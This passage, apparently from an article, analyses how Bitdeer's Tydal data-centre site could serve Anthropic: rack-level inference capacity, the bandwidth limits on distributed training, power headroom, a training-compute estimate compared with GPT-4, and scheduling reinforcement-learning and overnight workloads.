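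A site of almost any size can serve a model because each rack can work on its own. A model with 2 trillion one-byte weights, for example, would need 2 terabytes of memory per copy. That is about a tenth of the memory in a Vera Rubin rack, and the rest can hold the text of conversations in progress. Each of Volta's 500 racks could serve different users, and the failure of one would reduce Anthropic's capacity at the site by 0.2%. Volta could also start with a few racks and add more each week.

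The largest training runs need far more closely connected chips. Usually, each group of chips processes different text and calculates adjustments to the model's weights. All the groups must then combine their adjustments before any of them can start the next step. If Tydal and a distant site trained the 2-trillion-weight model together, with two bytes per adjustment, Tydal would have to send about 4 terabytes at every step. This would take 32 seconds over a one-terabit-per-second link, and the chips might spend much of that time waiting.

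Engineers can reduce the traffic by compressing the adjustments or combining them less often. Both methods complicate training and can make the model worse, so Anthropic would probably prefer to do its largest runs on one big campus or several close together. Amazon and Google each planned to have roughly eight times Tydal's capacity running for Anthropic by the end of 2026.

Tydal also has little room to grow. Even if Bitdeer used all 225 megawatts of electrical capacity for AI, the computers would get about 205 megawatts, assuming a ratio of total power to computing power of 1.1. Bitdeer has set aside the two additional halls for other uses, including its own AI cloud.

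Tydal is still large enough for serious training. Nvidia's preliminary figure for each Rubin GPU is 35 petaflops in low-precision training. At 30% of that speed, 36,000 GPUs would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Tydal could therefore perform more than 100 times as many in those 90 days, although this overstates the difference because GPT-4's training used more precise arithmetic.

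Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, would suit Tydal particularly well. The model attempts many tasks, such as fixing software bugs, and a grading program scores the results. Generating the attempts uses most of the same software as serving customers, and the attempts can run separately. Tydal could generate them and send the results to a larger site that updates the model. The larger site would have to send new weights back regularly, but much less often than in the shared training run described above.

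Anthropic can also combine these uses over a day. European customers will probably send most of their requests during working hours, leaving machines free at night. The orchestration layer could then send research jobs to Tydal, or requests from American users who are still at work. A fixed reservation for Europe would prevent some of this, so Anthropic has a financial reason to keep the site's use flexible.
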